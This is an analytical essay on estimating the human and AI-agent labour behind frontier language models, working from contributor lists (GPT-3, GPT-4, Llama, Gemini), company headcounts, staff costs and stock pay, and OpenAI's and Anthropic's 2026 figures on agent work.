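*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, lists 31 authors. Cottier and colleagues put the number of contributors at 25. They may have left out people who didn't build or test the model. Removing the four authors whose research was on bias, misuse or policy leaves 27. The paper describes what each author did, for example that Ben Mann and Alec Radford collected and filtered the training data, but it doesn't give anyone's hours. One author, Jared Kaplan, was also at Johns Hopkins University, so he presumably didn't work full-time for OpenAI.

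By contrast, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits people for specific tasks. It divides the work among six teams, from pretraining (the main stage of training) to deployment, with dozens of tasks within them. These include "Training run babysitting" and "Authorship & credit attribution", the second of which has one name under it. A bibliography entry won't show these details, and the report may appear to have a single author because OpenAI asks readers to cite it as "OpenAI (2023)".

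The GPT-4 credits list people for kinds of work that the GPT-3 paper, three years earlier, only acknowledged with thanks. Brown and colleagues thanked Greg Brockman, Michael Petrov, Brooke Chan and Chelsea Voss for helping to run GPT-3's evaluations, but did not list them as authors. In the GPT-4 credits, evaluation has its own team with 14 core contributors and a long list of helpers. The number of contributors in Cottier and colleagues' study rises from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4, about elevenfold. Some of that increase is real growth, since the later project was much larger, and some comes from a more generous rule for who gets listed, but the lists don't show how much is due to each.

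Meta's lists grew similarly. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on an openly released model, names 68 people as leaders, core contributors or contributors. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) names about 557. That count is approximate because two of the names appear twice in a row.

Meta defined its contributor categories for Llama 3 by time, which is unusual. Core contributors worked on the model for at least two-thirds of the project's duration, and contributors for at least one-fifth. In the estimate for Gemini Ultra, by contrast, a contributor counts as only about 1% of a full-time job.

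Other lists contain less information. Apple's *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) lists its contributors "in random order". The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), on Google's family of open models, lists them alphabetically, so the position of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, doesn't reflect his seniority. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) still named leads for particular areas, such as audio and visual perception. This method can't be used on a report that names nobody.

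Applying the 20% median to all the lists with a known count gives these results:

| Model and year of report | People named | Arrangement of the credits | Full-time workers at 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 31 | authors, with a line on what each did | 6 |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 68 | leaders, core contributors, contributors | 14 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 284 | teams and tasks, with core contributors in each team | 57 |
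| Gemini 1.0, 2023 | 941 | core contributors and contributors listed separately | 188 |
| Llama 3, 2024 | about 557 | two groups defined by time on the project | 111 |
| Gemini 2.5, 2025 | 3,295 | authors, in an order that starts with a hidden message | 659 |

The Gemini 2.5 paper lists more than a hundred times as many people as the GPT-3 paper and nearly twelve times as many as the GPT-4 report. Teams grew over the five years from GPT-3 to Gemini 2.5, but much of the gap is probably because Google credits people for smaller contributions than OpenAI does. Google's first Gemini list was already three times as long as OpenAI's GPT-4 list, which was published the same year for a model of the same generation.

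### What makes a list too long

Contributor lists overstate effort partly because they credit some people as a courtesy. The GPT-4 credits include 24 entries for work on communications, legal matters, and contracts and finance. Some of the people listed there also did work that counts, but most of the 24 entries would drop out if the count included only people without whom OpenAI could not have released the same model. Lists also include senior managers. Hassabis runs an organisation with many projects, so counting 20% of his time towards Gemma 4 would be far too generous.

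Being listed on a widely cited paper helps a researcher's career, and a manager may find it easier to name a whole department than to work out who did what. Both incentives lengthen author lists. Readers of the Slashdot story suggested both as explanations for the 3,295 authors, though they were guessing.

A report may also cover work that didn't go into the released model. Meta's Llama 3 report describes experiments with image, video and speech versions that were not yet ready for release. The contributor list doesn't separate the people who ran these experiments from those who built the language model, so an estimator can't exclude them to count only the labour behind the released model.

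Careless counting also inflates the total. Greg Brockman appears under at least eight headings in the GPT-4 credits. Another contributor appears as "Michael (Rai) Pokorny", "Michael Rai Pokorny" and "Rai Pokorny", which a program that removes only exact duplicates would count as three people. The report also names about 40 outside experts who tested the model before release. An estimate should include them only if it is meant to cover outside testers, and should then count only a few days of work for each.

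### What makes a list too short

Infrastructure staff are the most obvious omission. The GPT-3 paper names six people who optimised OpenAI's clusters, but thanks "the entire OpenAI infrastructure and supercomputing teams" without naming them. For GPT-4, OpenAI thanked Microsoft Azure for designing and managing infrastructure, again without names. Microsoft engineers kept the training cluster working, and a developer with its own data centres might have listed the people who did that job.

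A minimum like Meta's leaves out people with short but important roles. One-fifth of a year-long project is about ten weeks, so someone who spent two months solving a problem that had held up everyone else, and then left the project, would not meet it. Meta thanks about 180 more people for "helpful contributions" to Llama 3, and some of them may have had roles like this.

Annotators are often the largest omission from contributor lists. Meta describes Llama 3 as the work of a large number of people at Meta, so its list leaves out the employees of outside firms. Yet the company used "millions of human instructions and preference judgments" to train the model. If each took five minutes, every million would take about 83,000 hours, or 46 working years. The GPT-4 credits list the managers of OpenAI's "human data" operations under their own titles but have no heading for the people who produced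 the data.

Omitted contributors and courtesy credits don't offset each other predictably. A list with a low bar for inclusion, such as Google's, probably has far more extra names than missing ones, though each extra name may represent very little work. The GPT-3 list probably has more missing names than extra ones.

### Working from roles instead of one average

Llama 3 is the one model here for which the developer's own definitions can test the 20% assumption. The list has 236 core contributors and about 321 others. If everyone worked full time while on the project, and nobody stayed longer than their category required, the core group makes 157 full-time workers and the rest 64:

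$$236 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 321 \times \tfrac{1}{5} \approx 221$$

That is an average of 40% each, twice the median that Cottier and colleagues used. If the core contributors worked for the whole project and the others for just under two-thirds of it, the total would be about 450 full-time workers, an average of 81% each.

Meta left the people with the smallest shares off its list, which most developers don't do. Adding the 180 or so people in the acknowledgements at 5% each lowers the minimum average to 31%. More important, Meta's definition is based on how much of the project's duration somebody worked on it, and an engineer could work on Llama 3 from start to finish while spending half of every week on something else. If that was typical, the minimum for the people on the list falls to 20%, the same as Cottier and colleagues' median. Their assumption therefore looks reasonable for a list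 that includes minor contributors, but probably too low for one like Meta's.

The GPT-4 credits don't define categories by time, but they do separate core contributors from everyone else. Removing the repeats leaves about 85 core contributors, so some 199 of the 284 people had lesser roles. An estimator can give each group its own fraction:

| Assumed FTE fractions | Full-time workers | Engineer-years over 18 months |
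|---|---|---|
| 20% for everyone | 57 | 85 |
| core two-thirds, others 5% | 67 | 100 |
| core two-thirds, others 20% | 97 | 145 |

The last row borrows Meta's minimums. OpenAI's core contributors may not have worked the same way, and some led work on the product or the launch, which may have taken only a few months. Still, a flat 20% gives the same 57 full-time workers as assuming that the core group gave two-thirds of its time and the other 199 people gave none. Those 199 include nine of the ten people whom OpenAI credits with scaling up the computing cluster for pretraining, and more than half of those it credits with the pretraining data. These people must have spent some time on the model, so 57 is more likely to be too low than too high.

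Comparing lists across models can also limit how much effort to attribute to each person. Since nobody can exceed one FTE, someone named in three reports for models built over the same months can have spent, on average, at most a third of their time on each. Matching names by hand is laborious, and common names need checking, but it replaces part of the guess with evidence. It works best for a company that releases several models a year and names people in every report.

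## Estimating effort from company headcounts and accounts

When a developer publishes no contributor list, an estimator can start with the company's total headcount and narrow it to the effort spent on one model. The estimator can also work from the company's spending on staff, which helps when nobody has published a headcount for the right date.

### From headcount to engineer-years

The top-down method multiplies four numbers:

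$$E = N \times s \times m \times T$$

Here $N$ is the headcount, $s$ the fraction of employees who do technical work, $m$ the fraction of their time spent on the model, and $T$ the development period in years. A hypothetical company with 5,000 employees, 40% of them technical, has 2,000 technical staff. If 30% of those work full time on the next model, the team is 600 people, who put in 600 × 0.75 = 450 engineer-years over nine months. The total is the same if all 2,000 technical staff spend 30% of their time on the model.

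Another outsider might guess that 25% of the same company's employees are technical and that 15% of those work on the model. That gives 5,000 × 0.25 × 0.15 × 0.75, or about 140 engineer-years. One total is more than three times the other, even though both people used the correct headcount and dates and their guesses seem reasonable.

Part of that gap may come from inconsistent definitions. If "technical" covers everyone who writes code, including app developers, a high fraction of employees are technical but a low fraction of those work on the next model. If it covers only those who train and test models, fewer employees are technical but a larger fraction of them work on the next model. With the narrow definition, 25% of employees could be technical and 48% of those could be working on the model, which again gives 600 people. An estimator who uses the narrow definition to count technical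 staff, but the broad definition's lower fraction for those working on the model, excludes the app developers twice.

For a real company, the best recent headcount is Anthropic's. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, the company had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. Neither guess about the fractions comes from Anthropic, and nor does the nine-month period:

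| Assumed fractions | Invented company, 5,000 staff | Anthropic, 5,300 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 40% technical, 30% of their time on the model | 450 engineer-years | 477 engineer-years |
| 25% technical, 15% of their time on the model | 141 engineer-years | 149 engineer-years |

The Anthropic column is also too high for any model that the company built while it was growing, because 5,300 is the headcount on the last day. If Anthropic had half as many people nine months earlier and hired steadily, its average headcount over the period was 3,975, and the two estimates fall to 358 and 112 engineer-years. The starting figure is invented. When headcounts for several dates exist, it is better to work month by month:

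$$E = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{j} N_j \, s_j \, m_j$$

where $j$ runs over the months of development.

A headcount can set a ceiling without any guess about what fraction of employees worked on a model. If a company never had more than 5,300 employees during a nine-month project, it cannot have put more than 5,300 × 0.75 = 3,975 engineer-years into the model, even if every employee worked on nothing else. This ceiling is too high to use as an estimate, but it means that a report of 5,000 engineer-years for the project would have to be wrong or include outside workers.

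### Where headcounts come from

Epoch AI keeps the most useful public collection of staff counts, with 51 records covering 11 companies. Each record gives the date the count applies to, the date it was reported, the type of source, and a rating of "Confident" or "Likely" based on how credible and specific the source is. Only five of the records list a second source, so most of the counts rest on a single statement or news story.

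Reporters generally rely on insiders or on documents someone has given them. Epoch AI considers official announcements more credible, but warns that companies sometimes make false claims despite the legal risk. Headcount statements are probably more often vague than false. An executive who mentions "about 2,000 people" may be rounding, including staff who have accepted an offer but not yet started, or remembering last quarter's figure.

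The oldest kind of record in the database is a tax form. OpenAI started as a non-profit, and its American tax return for 2016 lists the "Total number of individuals employed in calendar year 2016" as 52. Epoch AI enters this as a staff count for 31 December 2016, rated "Confident". But the figure covers everyone who worked there at any point in the year, including those who had left by December. This is the broadest of the three official definitions of headcount and gives the highest number. The difference is small at a young organisation with few departures, but at a company that hires and loses hundreds of people a year, the same form could greatly overstate the year-end headcount. Epoch AI notes that the New York Times also gave the figure of 52, probably from the same form, so the newspaper's figure isn't independent confirmation.

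Press reports fill in the years that follow. The Information reported in 2023 that OpenAI had grown from 375 employees in February to 770, and Anthropic from 85 at the start of the year to 300. Together with the figures above, they make a short series:

| Company | Date | Headcount | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2016, anyone employed during the year | 52 | tax return |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | press |
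| OpenAI | later in 2023 | 770 | press |
| Anthropic | start of 2023 | 85 | press |
| Anthropic | later in 2023 | 300 | press |
| Anthropic | end of September 2026 | 5,300 | filing to go public |

Market-research firms sell headcounts for thousands of companies, often monthly. These figures may combine public statements, job advertisements and professional networking profiles, and buyers can rarely tell which source a number came from. Epoch AI excludes them because it wants a free resource whose sources anyone can check.

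Anyone can also count profiles by searching a networking site for people who name the company as their employer. The count will include people who have left without updating their profile, contractors who name the client instead of their agency, and advisers who work there one day a month. It will miss staff who have no profile or who hide their employer to avoid recruiters. Unlike every other source of headcounts, profiles include job titles, so checking a sample of 200 by hand could give a rough estimate of the fraction of staff who are technical. The sample still wouldn't show which model those people work on.

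Some published figures are calculated from a company's reported headcount, so they can't independently confirm it. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, puts Anthropic's revenue per employee at $6.6 million. This divides the last twelve months' revenue by the latest annual headcount the company has reported. Multiplying $6.6 million by 5,300 gives about $35 billion. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which would leave a little under $2 billion for the last quarter of 2025, a plausible amount for a company growing that fast. The ratio therefore seems to use the same 5,300, and working backwards from it would only reproduce that number.

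### Whole companies and divisions

Headcounts for OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure different things. OpenAI's covers the whole company, including recruiters, accountants and sales staff. Google has many businesses besides AI, so Epoch AI records only the staff of its main AI division, and warns that the comparison is not exact. Many OpenAI employees do support work that Google employees outside that division do. The division's headcount may also omit some Google employees who work on AI research or products.

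The same fraction of technical staff cannot be right for both an independent company and a division that shares its parent's staff. Suppose each has 1,000 engineers and researchers. The independent company has another 1,500 people in sales, finance and support, while the division has 250 support staff and uses its parent's lawyers and salespeople. Assuming that 40% of staff are technical gives the correct 1,000 for the independent company but only 500 for the division, where the correct fraction is 80%.

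Outsourcing makes headcounts harder still to compare, as the raters who work on Gemini for an outside firm show.

### Why headcount growth overstates growth in model-building

Anthropic's headcount rose nearly eighteenfold between the 2023 press report and the end of September 2026. An estimator who applies the same two fractions to both headcounts, and assumes that development takes as long as before, will conclude that the labour behind each model rose by the same factor. That conclusion is right only if the company kept hiring the same mix of people.

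Its recruitment pages suggest that it has not. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the open positions at leading developers in early March 2026 and compared them with the year before. At Anthropic and OpenAI, sales and sales-related work, which they call "go-to-market", had become the largest category:

| Percentage of open positions | Anthropic | OpenAI |
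|---|---|---|
| Sales-related, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales-related, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| of which helping customers adopt AI, a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| of which helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Many people who help customers adopt AI have technical titles, such as Forward Deployed Engineer, Solutions Architect or AI Success Engineer, but don't train models. They account for well over half of OpenAI's sales-related openings. Anyone who estimates the technical fraction by counting job titles that contain "engineer" will include many of them, and the error grows as the companies sell more.

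Other openings are for engineers who don't build the main models. OpenAI had 21 positions for designing its own chips, 15 for a consumer device and seven for robotics. Denain and Hutcheson put the 21 chip positions at 3% of OpenAI's listings, which implies roughly 700 openings, about 50 of them in research. OpenAI therefore had almost as many openings for these three projects combined as for research. Anthropic had no openings for chip design, since it doesn't develop its own, but it was hiring engineers to direct the outside firms that design and build its data centres.

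The research shares of 12% and 7% leave out many people who help build models, such as engineers who work on training infrastructure. The remaining positions at both companies include these engineers as well as product developers, lawyers and accountants, so neither share is an estimate of the technical fraction.

When a company changes the mix of people it hires, its job openings reflect the change sooner than its workforce does. Suppose a company with 2,500 employees, half of them technical, hires another 2,500, of whom 30% are technical. It now has 1,250 + 750 = 2,000 technical staff out of 5,000. An estimator who still assumed that half the employees were technical would get 2,500, which is 25% too high, and would conclude that the technical staff had doubled when it had grown by 60%.

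Job postings are weak evidence for an adjustment of this kind. They describe the people a company wants, so a team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one advertisement for a research engineer could lead to ten hires, one, or none. If each research posting at Anthropic led to five hires and each sales posting to one, the company would hire about twice as many researchers as salespeople, despite having far fewer research postings. Hard-to-fill jobs also stay listed longer, and companies approach some well-known researchers without advertising a job.

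The direction of the change is still fairly convincing because it appears at both companies and fits their rapid revenue growth. This is a good reason to lower the technical fraction for recent years, but it doesn't show how far to lower it. Google DeepMind's postings don't help with this question because Google's existing sales organisation distributes Gemini.

### From staff costs to people

A company's accounts may give its spending on staff when no headcount is available. If $S$ is the cost of the research staff over some period and $w$ the cost of one full-time worker for a year, the effort on all research in that period is

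$$E_{\text{research}} = \frac{S}{w}$$

and multiplying by the fraction of research time that went on one model gives the engineer-years for that model. The length of the period is already included. Nine months of staff costs divided by a yearly cost per person gives nine months' worth of engineer-years, and multiplying by 0.75 again would take off a quarter of the work by mistake.

In 2022, the year it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI was projecting that it would spend $89.31 million on staff, $416.45 million on computing and data, and $38.75 million on other operating costs, according to a press report quoted in Epoch AI's database. The staff figure covers all employees, with no separate figure for researchers. It probably leaves out most of the annotators' work, because payments for training data are counted under computing and data.

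The cost per employee has to come from elsewhere. Cottier and colleagues' range for the same generation of models was $210,000 to $690,000 a year, with a median of $330,000. At the median, $89.31 million pays for 271 people for a year. The contributor list in GPT-4's report led to estimates of between 57 and 97 full-time workers, depending on how much time each contributor gave. Dividing one by the other shows what fraction of OpenAI's staff would have had to be working on GPT-4:

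| Yearly cost per employee | Full-time employees in 2022 | Fraction on GPT-4, if it had 57 full-time workers | Fraction on GPT-4, if it had 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $210,000 | 425 | 13% | 23% |
| $330,000 | 271 | 21% | 36% |
| $690,000 | 129 | 44% | 75% |

The middle row best fits the headcount that The Information reported. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023 and was growing, so it can hardly have averaged 425 the year before. An average of 129 also seems unlikely, because the headcount would have had to nearly triple by February. If OpenAI averaged 300 people over the year, each cost about $298,000, close to the median that Cottier and colleagues assumed.

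The middle row implies that between a fifth and just over a third of the company's working time went on GPT-4. That is believable for a company that was also running a paid service, developing an image generator and preparing ChatGPT, which it released that November. The two calculations share no numbers, so their agreement is some evidence for both. One starts from named people and a guess about their time, and the other from a budget and a guess about pay. The agreement can't confirm either total precisely, because any share from 15% to 50% would also have seemed believable.

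The $89.31 million staff figure is a projection, so actual spending may have differed, and it is unclear from the report whether it includes company stock. If it covers only salaries and benefits, the cost per person should be lower and the number of people higher. Cottier and colleagues' figures without stock are $175,000 to $224,000 per person a year, which would mean 400 to 510 employees, more than OpenAI had the following February. So either the $89.31 million includes some stock, or OpenAI paid higher salaries than those on the websites used for Cottier and colleagues' figures.

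### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic has the largest published staff cost with a matching headcount in recent years. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports employee compensation of $1.7 billion for July to September 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month. That is about $1.28 million per employee per year, nearly four times the median in the OpenAI example.

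Old pay assumptions give headcounts that are far too high when applied to these accounts. At $330,000 per person per year, $1.7 billion would pay for about 5,150 person-years of work in a single quarter, which implies a staff of 20,600. Even at $690,000, the estimate would be 9,900 people, almost twice the true number. The accounts method needs a cost per employee for the same company and period.

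Taking the cost per person from the accounts makes the calculation circular. Kabir's monthly figure is $1.7 billion divided by three months and by 5,300 people, so using it to convert the $1.7 billion back into people gives 5,300 again. For a company that publishes its headcount, total staff cost therefore adds nothing to the top-down method. The accounts help only if they list research staff's pay separately, or if the estimator has independent evidence of what researchers earn.

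Even then, dividing by the average cost of all employees gives too high a count of researchers, because researchers usually cost more than their colleagues. Suppose 40% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are technical and each costs twice as much as a non-technical employee. The 2,120 technical staff would then account for 57% of the pay, or $971 million in the quarter. Dividing that by the average cost of $320,760 per employee per quarter gives about 3,030 people, which is 43% too many.

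Subtracting computing from a company's total costs can greatly overstate what it spends on staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, so its operating costs were about $16.98 billion. Subtracting the $8.945 billion spent on computing and infrastructure leaves $8.03 billion. At the third quarter's cost per employee, that would pay for 12,500 people, more than twice as many as the company had in September. The remainder evidently includes other large costs, some of which may be fees to the cloud companies through whose marketplaces Anthropic sells nearly half of its services.

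These figures are also interim. Auditors check a company's annual accounts, but normally give a single quarter's figures only a lighter review or none. Kabir took the $1.7 billion from an update to the prospectus, probably Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 2 November. Its cover carries a warning that the information "is not complete and may be changed". Only a very large correction would matter here, given how little anyone knows about what fraction of staff worked on each model.

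### Pay in company stock

AI companies pay much of their compensation in stock, which makes staff costs a poor guide to the amount of work. Accountants generally value a stock award on the day the company grants it and spread that value over the years the employee has to stay to receive it. If two engineers do the same job and each get 10,000 shares over four years, but one joined when a share was worth $20 and the other when it was worth $200, the first adds $50,000 a year to staff costs and the second adds $500,000. In practice, later recruits usually get fewer shares, which narrows the gap.

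Anthropic's results suggest how large stock-based pay can be. According to Nolan, the company had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, but a profit of $1.6 billion excluding stock-based pay and non-cash charitable donations. Those two items therefore came to about $2.3 billion. Stock-based pay was at most that amount, and the donations may have been a sizeable part of the total. For comparison, two quarters of total compensation at the July to September level would be $3.4 billion.

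Some private companies promise stock that employees receive only if the company goes public or is acquired. Under American accounting rules, the company records no cost for this stock until that happens, then records everything employees have earned so far at once. The accounts for the quarter of a listing can therefore include pay for several years of work. A headcount estimated from that quarter's costs would be far too high, and estimates for the earlier years would be too low.

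One way round the problem is to leave stock out of both the staff cost and the cost per person. Suppose a research division spends $100 million on salaries and benefits and another $150 million on stock, and the average researcher costs $250,000 in salary and benefits. The division then has $100 million / $250,000 = 400 people. Including stock only in the staff cost would give $250 million / $250,000 = 1,000 people, and including it only in the cost per person would give $100 million / $625,000 = 160. Cash pay also changes less from year to year than stock does, so an estimate from a neighbouring year is more likely to be usable.

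### Averages and year-ends

Staff costs accumulate over a period, while a headcount usually describes a single day, so dividing one by the other gives a misleading cost per employee at a growing company. Kabir's figure of $106,920 a month uses Anthropic's headcount at the end of the quarter. If Anthropic had started July with 4,300 people, a number invented for illustration, its average headcount over the quarter would have been 4,800 and the cost per employee about $118,000 a month. The true cost per employee was therefore probably higher than Kabir's figure, and dividing another company's staff costs by that figure will overestimate its headcount.

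British companies must state their average number of employees in their annual accounts. They add up the number employed in each month and divide by the number of months. This suits the accounts method because the cost and the headcount then cover the same period. The average counts everyone with a contract of employment, whatever their hours, so it is a headcount and not a number of full-time equivalents. Because it covers the whole year, a growing company's published average will be lower than the number its managers quote to journalists at about the same time.

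### Staff on another company's payroll

Google DeepMind's London company files accounts of this kind. They are useful because Google's own accounts don't show what a single model costs, but they may not cover the whole division. The division also has researchers in the United States and elsewhere, and other companies in the group can employ them. If a division of 5,000 people had 2,000 on the British payroll, accurate British accounts would still leave out 60% of the staff.

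Payments between companies in a group can also hide staff. If an American subsidiary lends 500 engineers to a British one and bills it for their time, the British accounts will probably show a charge for services but not count the engineers as employees. If the British company lends staff to the American one, they stay in the British headcount and wage bill even though they are working on the American company's project. Anyone who adds up the costs of several subsidiaries can count the same work twice, as pay in the lender's accounts and as a service charge in the borrower's.

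A prospectus avoids most of this because its accounts combine the whole group and cancel out payments within it. MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) each published one before listing in Hong Kong. The estimator should use only the pay within research and development costs, since the total can also include computing. MiniMax's research staff also develop video models, so their pay covers more than one kind of model. Where accounting rules allow a company to treat some development spending as an asset, the pay in that spending is recorded as an expense only in later years. Dividing the reported research expense by a yearly cost per person will then miss some of the people who did the work.

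## Counting the work done by AI agents

Author lists, headcounts and staff costs all miss the work that AI agents do. A developer that runs agents on its own chips probably records their cost under computing. A count of people still covers nearly all the labour behind older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, because OpenAI's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents even at the start of 2026. Since then, agents have taken over enough of the work that two models with the same number of engineer-years, which count only human work, may have taken very different amounts of work in total.

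### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the staff's working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio into 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day. Many agents run at once, so the ratio doesn't mean any single agent did three days of research in one.

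OpenAI calls every member of this organisation a "researcher", whatever their job. Its figures cover "most, but not all" use of coding agents, because the staff's tools change quickly. OpenAI doesn't say how much is missing. If "most" means more than half of the running time, the true ratio was between 3.1 and 6.2.

OpenAI updated the figures on 18 November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for an average of 5.7 agent-workdays a day per researcher in October, and more than two thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. Such counts in the September report include subagents, which an agent starts by itself, so a researcher with four agents running may have launched only one.

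| | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday (August) or per researcher per day (October) | 3.1 | 5.7 | 1.8 times |
| Median researcher's daily use, at list prices | just over $600 | $2,400 | about 4 times |

The list prices are what OpenAI charges outside developers. A fourfold rise in value in about two months fits the trend Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. But running time less than doubled, so the value of each hour seems to have roughly doubled. Researchers may have switched to more expensive models, or their agents may have produced more text per hour. The comparison is rough because one row gives averages and the other medians. Still, the two rows give very different estimates of how fast agent labour grew that autumn.

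Multiplying the median by the number of researchers underestimates the total, because a few people use agents far more than everyone else. In August the 90th percentile was above $7,000 a day. If the August median covers the same people, the top tenth spent at least $7,000 each and the next four tenths at least $600 each, so the average was at least $940 even if the other half spent nothing. For 100 researchers, that is $94,000 a day or more, compared with $60,000 using the median.

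Applying a recent ratio to a model's whole development period is also a mistake. Suppose a company with OpenAI's usage developed a model from January to mid-August 2026. Even if its agents' running time had equalled human working time from January to May, then climbed steadily to 3.1 times human working time, the average would have been about 1.35 agent-workdays per human workday. Using 3.1 for the whole period would more than double the estimated running time.

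### How often agents succeed

An agent may run for an hour and produce nothing useful, so OpenAI also estimates how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcome of each task and estimate how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

The November update gives success rates for work that agents finished without anyone stepping in. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers changed what they delegated over those months, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

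The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in a TechRadar article on the November figures, gives a success rate of 79% for checking on training runs, but a failure rate of 75% for complex coding of inference software, which runs a model after training. Applying 46% to both would underestimate the agents' work on the first and overestimate it on the second.

People also help with many of the successes. In the six months before the September report, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. If such a task is six hours long, crediting the agent with all six hours leaves out the time the researcher spent correcting it.

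### Anthropic's measure

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee agents. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervised. The index weights each task by the human working time it represents, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings the index uses.

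If Claude led 26% of the work by human time, people led the other 74%, or 0.35 hours of Claude-led work for every hour of human-led work. OpenAI's ratio for the same month was 3.1, nearly nine times as high. The two companies measure different things, so this gap doesn't show that OpenAI had automated nine times as much of its research. OpenAI counts how long agents run, including when they fail or play a small part in a task that a person leads. Anthropic counts how long the work would take people, and credits Claude only where it did most of the task.

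An estimator cannot use either ratio to infer how much work agents do at another developer, such as Google DeepMind. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor measures like these, which would make its figure easier to trust.

### One team, three conversions

An estimator can convert agents' work into a figure comparable with engineer-years by using the agents' running time, the time people would have needed for the tasks the agents completed, or cost. The following example applies all three methods to one team.

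In this hypothetical example, ten researchers each work 250 eight-hour days, for a total of 10 engineer-years. Each researcher's agent use matches OpenAI's October averages of 5.7 agent-workdays of running time and $2,400 of use a day. Each researcher gives their agents four tasks a day, three that would take a person three hours each and one that would take six. The number and length of the tasks are invented, but the success rates are those OpenAI reported for tasks of those lengths.

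| Conversion | Calculation | Agents' effort |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 10 × 5.7 | 57 agent-years |
| Human time, tasks completed without help | 15,600 hours / 2,000 | 7.8 engineer-years |
| Human time, all tasks attempted | 37,500 hours / 2,000 | 18.8 engineer-years |
| Cost, at $330,000 per engineer | $6 million / $330,000 | 18.2 engineer-years |
| Cost, at $1.28 million per engineer | $6 million / $1.28 million | 4.7 engineer-years |

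An agent-year here is 250 agent-workdays. The highest figure is twelve times the lowest, although the agents did the same work in every row.

**Running time** is the easiest to measure because a company's computers can log it automatically. But an hour of running time can represent very different amounts of human work. An agent that finishes a three-hour coding task in half an hour adds 0.06 agent-workdays, a sixth of the human time it replaced. An agent that monitors a training run for 12 hours overnight adds 1.5 agent-workdays if waiting time is counted. A person might have checked the same run six times for five minutes each, which adds up to 0.06 of a workday.

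OpenAI's use of agents to monitor runs grew noticeably between January and August, so the second kind of error may be common there. Running several agents on the same problem and keeping the best answer also adds hours without a matching increase in results. If faster chips let an agent finish the same task in half the time, the company's agent-workdays fall even though the agents do just as much work.

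In June 2026, the heaviest 1% of daily Codex users at OpenAI each ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). Codex is the company's coding agent. Sixty hours equals 7.5 eight-hour workdays, but this doesn't show how many people it would take to do the same work.

**Human time** comes closest to what an engineer-year measures. With tasks sorted by length, the calculation is

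$$E_{\text{agents}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_b n_b \, p_b \, h_b$$

where $n_b$ is the number of tasks of length $b$ that agents attempt in the year, $p_b$ the fraction they complete, $h_b$ the hours a person would need for each, and $H$ the hours in a full-time year. The ten researchers hand over 7,500 tasks of three hours and 2,500 of six hours. That gives (7,500 × 0.46 × 3 + 2,500 × 0.35 × 6) / 2,000 = 7.8 engineer-years.

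The hours per task are the weakest part of the estimate. For its June report, OpenAI used a language model to read transcripts and estimate how long a person would have taken, and it describes the results as "directional rather than exact". *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind that report, found that the share of individual users who asked for at least one task of more than eight human hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year. This is good evidence that people now delegate larger tasks, but much weaker evidence of how many hours those tasks would have taken. If the estimated hours are twice the true figure, the 7.8 engineer-years fall to 3.9.

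Timing people on the same tasks is a better check, but each check takes as long as a person needs to do the task, so a developer could check only a small sample of its agents' work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

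Counting only completed tasks leaves out failed attempts that gave a researcher something to build on, but counting every attempt credits agents with work they never finished. Some failures are also discovered late. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026, and the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A classifier run on those three manuscripts on the day of release might well have counted them as successes.

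Using agents also takes up the researchers' own time. If each of the ten spends two hours a day writing instructions and checking results, that takes 2.5 of the team's 10 engineer-years. After subtracting that time, agents add 5.3 engineer-years to what the team could have done without them. The 2.5 engineer-years are human work, which a count of people already includes.

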